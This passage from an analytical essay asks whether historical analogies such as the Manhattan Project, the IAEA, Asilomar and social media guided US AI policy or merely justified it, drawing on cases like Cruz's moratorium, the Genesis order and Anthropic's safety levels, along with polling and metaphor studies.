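Cruz's other comparison, with the internet of the 1990s, fits his policies better. He proposed a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules, and said he had modelled it on the approach of Congress and President Clinton. He also cited a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes from 1998, which he said had stopped state laws from fragmenting online commerce. The 1998 law is a less direct precedent for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws than it sounds, because it originally lasted three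 years and restricted taxes, not safety rules. Even a close match would not show that he was guided by the comparison, since a politician who generally prefers light regulation would probably have supported the AI moratorium without any precedent.

### Genesis, Asilomar and social media

President Trump's Genesis order is the clearest case of a poor fit between analogy and policy, since its wartime language came with no new money or emergency powers. Deleting the Manhattan Project from the order would not change any duty, deadline or power in it. This is fairly strong evidence that the comparison did not shape the policy, although no private record shows how his staff chose it. They may have used it simply to motivate people at the national laboratories.

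The Manhattan Project analogy may well have guided the design of the programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed, although the programme left out government ownership. The analogy probably did not prompt the decision to race, since the commissioners' job was to examine the threat from China.

There is fairly strong evidence that the Asilomar analogy guided the design of Anthropic's policy, whose safety levels followed the biologists in requiring stricter precautions for greater danger. The Future of Life Institute borrowed little more than the setting and the idea of experts agreeing on principles. Anthropic also accepted the analogy's unwelcome implication that it might have to pause, but abandoned it when a pause began to look likely and expensive.

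The tests are harder to apply to Congress, whose 535 members act for different reasons. Richard Blumenthal does reasonably well on them. His bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230 follows directly from his complaint about social media, and he was still pressing for children's online safety legislation in 2026. Congress as a whole has done much less than he asked, but a failure to pass bills doesn't show that their sponsors were insincere. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws fits the lesson of social media, but also senators' ordinary wish to protect their states' powers.

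In July 2023 Blumenthal also likened AI to a gold rush in which "there are no rules" and hardly anyone to enforce them, and said he did not expect a pause. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, reads this as a belief that AI is inevitable, which leads legislators to give up on slowing it. The criticism is fair, but the lack of rules in a gold rush is also an argument for regulation, and Blumenthal did propose a regulator.

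### Whether the comparisons move opinion

An official who uses an analogy only to justify a decision still benefits if the analogy persuades people. There is little evidence that analogies about AI do this, and it is hard to find any experiment that tests whether a nuclear comparison changes people's views.

The closest evidence is a survey experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. In 2018 researchers told 2,000 American adults that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. These messages had little effect on what people wanted, and many favoured both military investment and cooperation with China. Because everyone had read about an arms race, the experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase itself.

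Polls suggest that Americans care about the race but do not draw Cruz's conclusion from it. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, and only 22% said it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Two months earlier, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter regulation and keeping the lead over China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose regulation. The poll did not test whether mentioning China reduced support for regulation, which would have required asking a randomly chosen half of the voters the same question without China in it.

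*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which participants judged hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random. The Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation. Comparisons with the IAEA have therefore not created an obvious public demand for an international agency, though the study didn't test the effect of analogies. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no difference. A nuclear comparison might therefore increase support for regulation if it made AI seem more dangerous. But the link between perceived risk and support is only a correlation, and the tiny average effect that Ghilani and colleagues found is a reason to expect little from a single comparison.

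Most people also don't seem to think of AI in these terms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, the largest of which were tools and brains, at 10% each, and search engines, at 9%. None of the groups was about nuclear weapons or social media, though about 1,160 answers fitted no group and some of those may have mentioned bombs. The question was also about how AI works, so somebody who fears AI as much as the bomb might still have called it a search engine.

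Cheng and colleagues then checked whether the metaphors predicted people's attitudes to AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt it. Adding the metaphors, and scores for how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, raised these figures to 21% and 18%. This doesn't show that metaphors create trust, because people who already trust AI may choose friendlier ones, and the study did not measure support for any law.

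Studies of what politicians say are no more conclusive. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 and identified three main themes: AI's enormous benefits, its inevitability and its role in promoting American values. She also found that senators tended to drop industry witnesses' caveats. Altman, for example, said that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. Leach selected representative passages and did not count analogies, so her work does not show whether nuclear weapons came up more often than social media, or whether either analogy changed a senator's mind.

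Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, identifies the same gap. It lists studies of metaphors in education, medicine, design and European law, but reports finding no academic analysis devoted to the metaphors of AI safety and security, where most of the nuclear comparisons appear.

### Why the same analogy can do both

The verdicts below are for the main uses of each analogy, and some of them rest on thin evidence.

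| Analogy | Stakes | Remedy | Who gets the blame | Main structural mismatch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Global catastrophe | International inspection | Governments that won't cooperate | Inspectors can account for plutonium, but people can copy model weights | Guides some research; did not hold Altman to licensing at home (moderate evidence) |
| Uranium and chips | Dangerous AI in many hands | Control of chips | Smugglers and states outside the club | A released model spreads without new chips | Guides research; partly justifies keeping a lead over China (weak) |
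| Mutual destruction | One state dominates the rest | Threats of sabotage | The state that bids for dominance | Hiding a project invites attack, while hiding missiles discouraged it | A teaching aid, according to its proponents |
| Arms race | Defeat by China | Fewer rules | Regulators | The nuclear race came with strict state control | Mostly justification when used against regulation (moderate) |
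| Manhattan Project | Defeat by a rival | A crash programme | Complacent governments | Private companies own and pay for frontier AI | Justification for Genesis (fairly strong); partial guide for Altman in 2015 (moderate) |
| Atomic scientists | Mass death from one's own work | Refuse, quit or campaign | The builders | AI developers have investors and competitors | Mostly a way of judging people; little evidence that it guides them |
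| Asilomar | Accidents of unknown size | A pause, then rules | Careless researchers | A pause can cost a company its customers | Guided the design of safety levels (fairly strong), but not once a pause looked costly |
| Social media | Slow harm, above all to children | Early laws, liability and audits | Congress and the platforms | Some AI dangers arise before release | Guided Blumenthal (moderate); unclear for Congress |

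Unlike most officials, a researcher who studies the bomb often has no policy to defend, and loses little if the history supports an unexpected conclusion. In Hatz's account, Ord concluded from the Manhattan Project's leaks that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because their rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it. Stafford and colleagues combined features of nuclear arms races and patent races in a model, and found that investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Someone looking only for support for safety spending would not have wanted that result, which is a good sign that the comparison was guiding the researchers.

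Presidents and chief executives more often have a budget, a product or a party position before they look for a precedent. They can then take the part of the history they need. The Manhattan Project is especially convenient because speakers can use it to convey urgency without accepting government ownership, secrecy or enormous public spending. The uranium comparison is harder to use this loosely because it concerns a particular object that officials can count.

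Timing can also help show whether an analogy shaped a decision or justified it. The United States began its main controls on AI chips in October 2022, and Sastry and colleagues published their detailed comparison of compute with uranium in 2024. That comparison cannot have guided the original decision, though officials may have had a similar idea earlier. It could still guide later decisions, such as how to track chips after a sale.

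An analogy first used to justify a decision can later influence people who take it seriously. Department of Energy staff have heard from the president and the energy secretary that their work is like a second Manhattan Project. If they come to believe it, they may ask for the money and powers that General Groves had.
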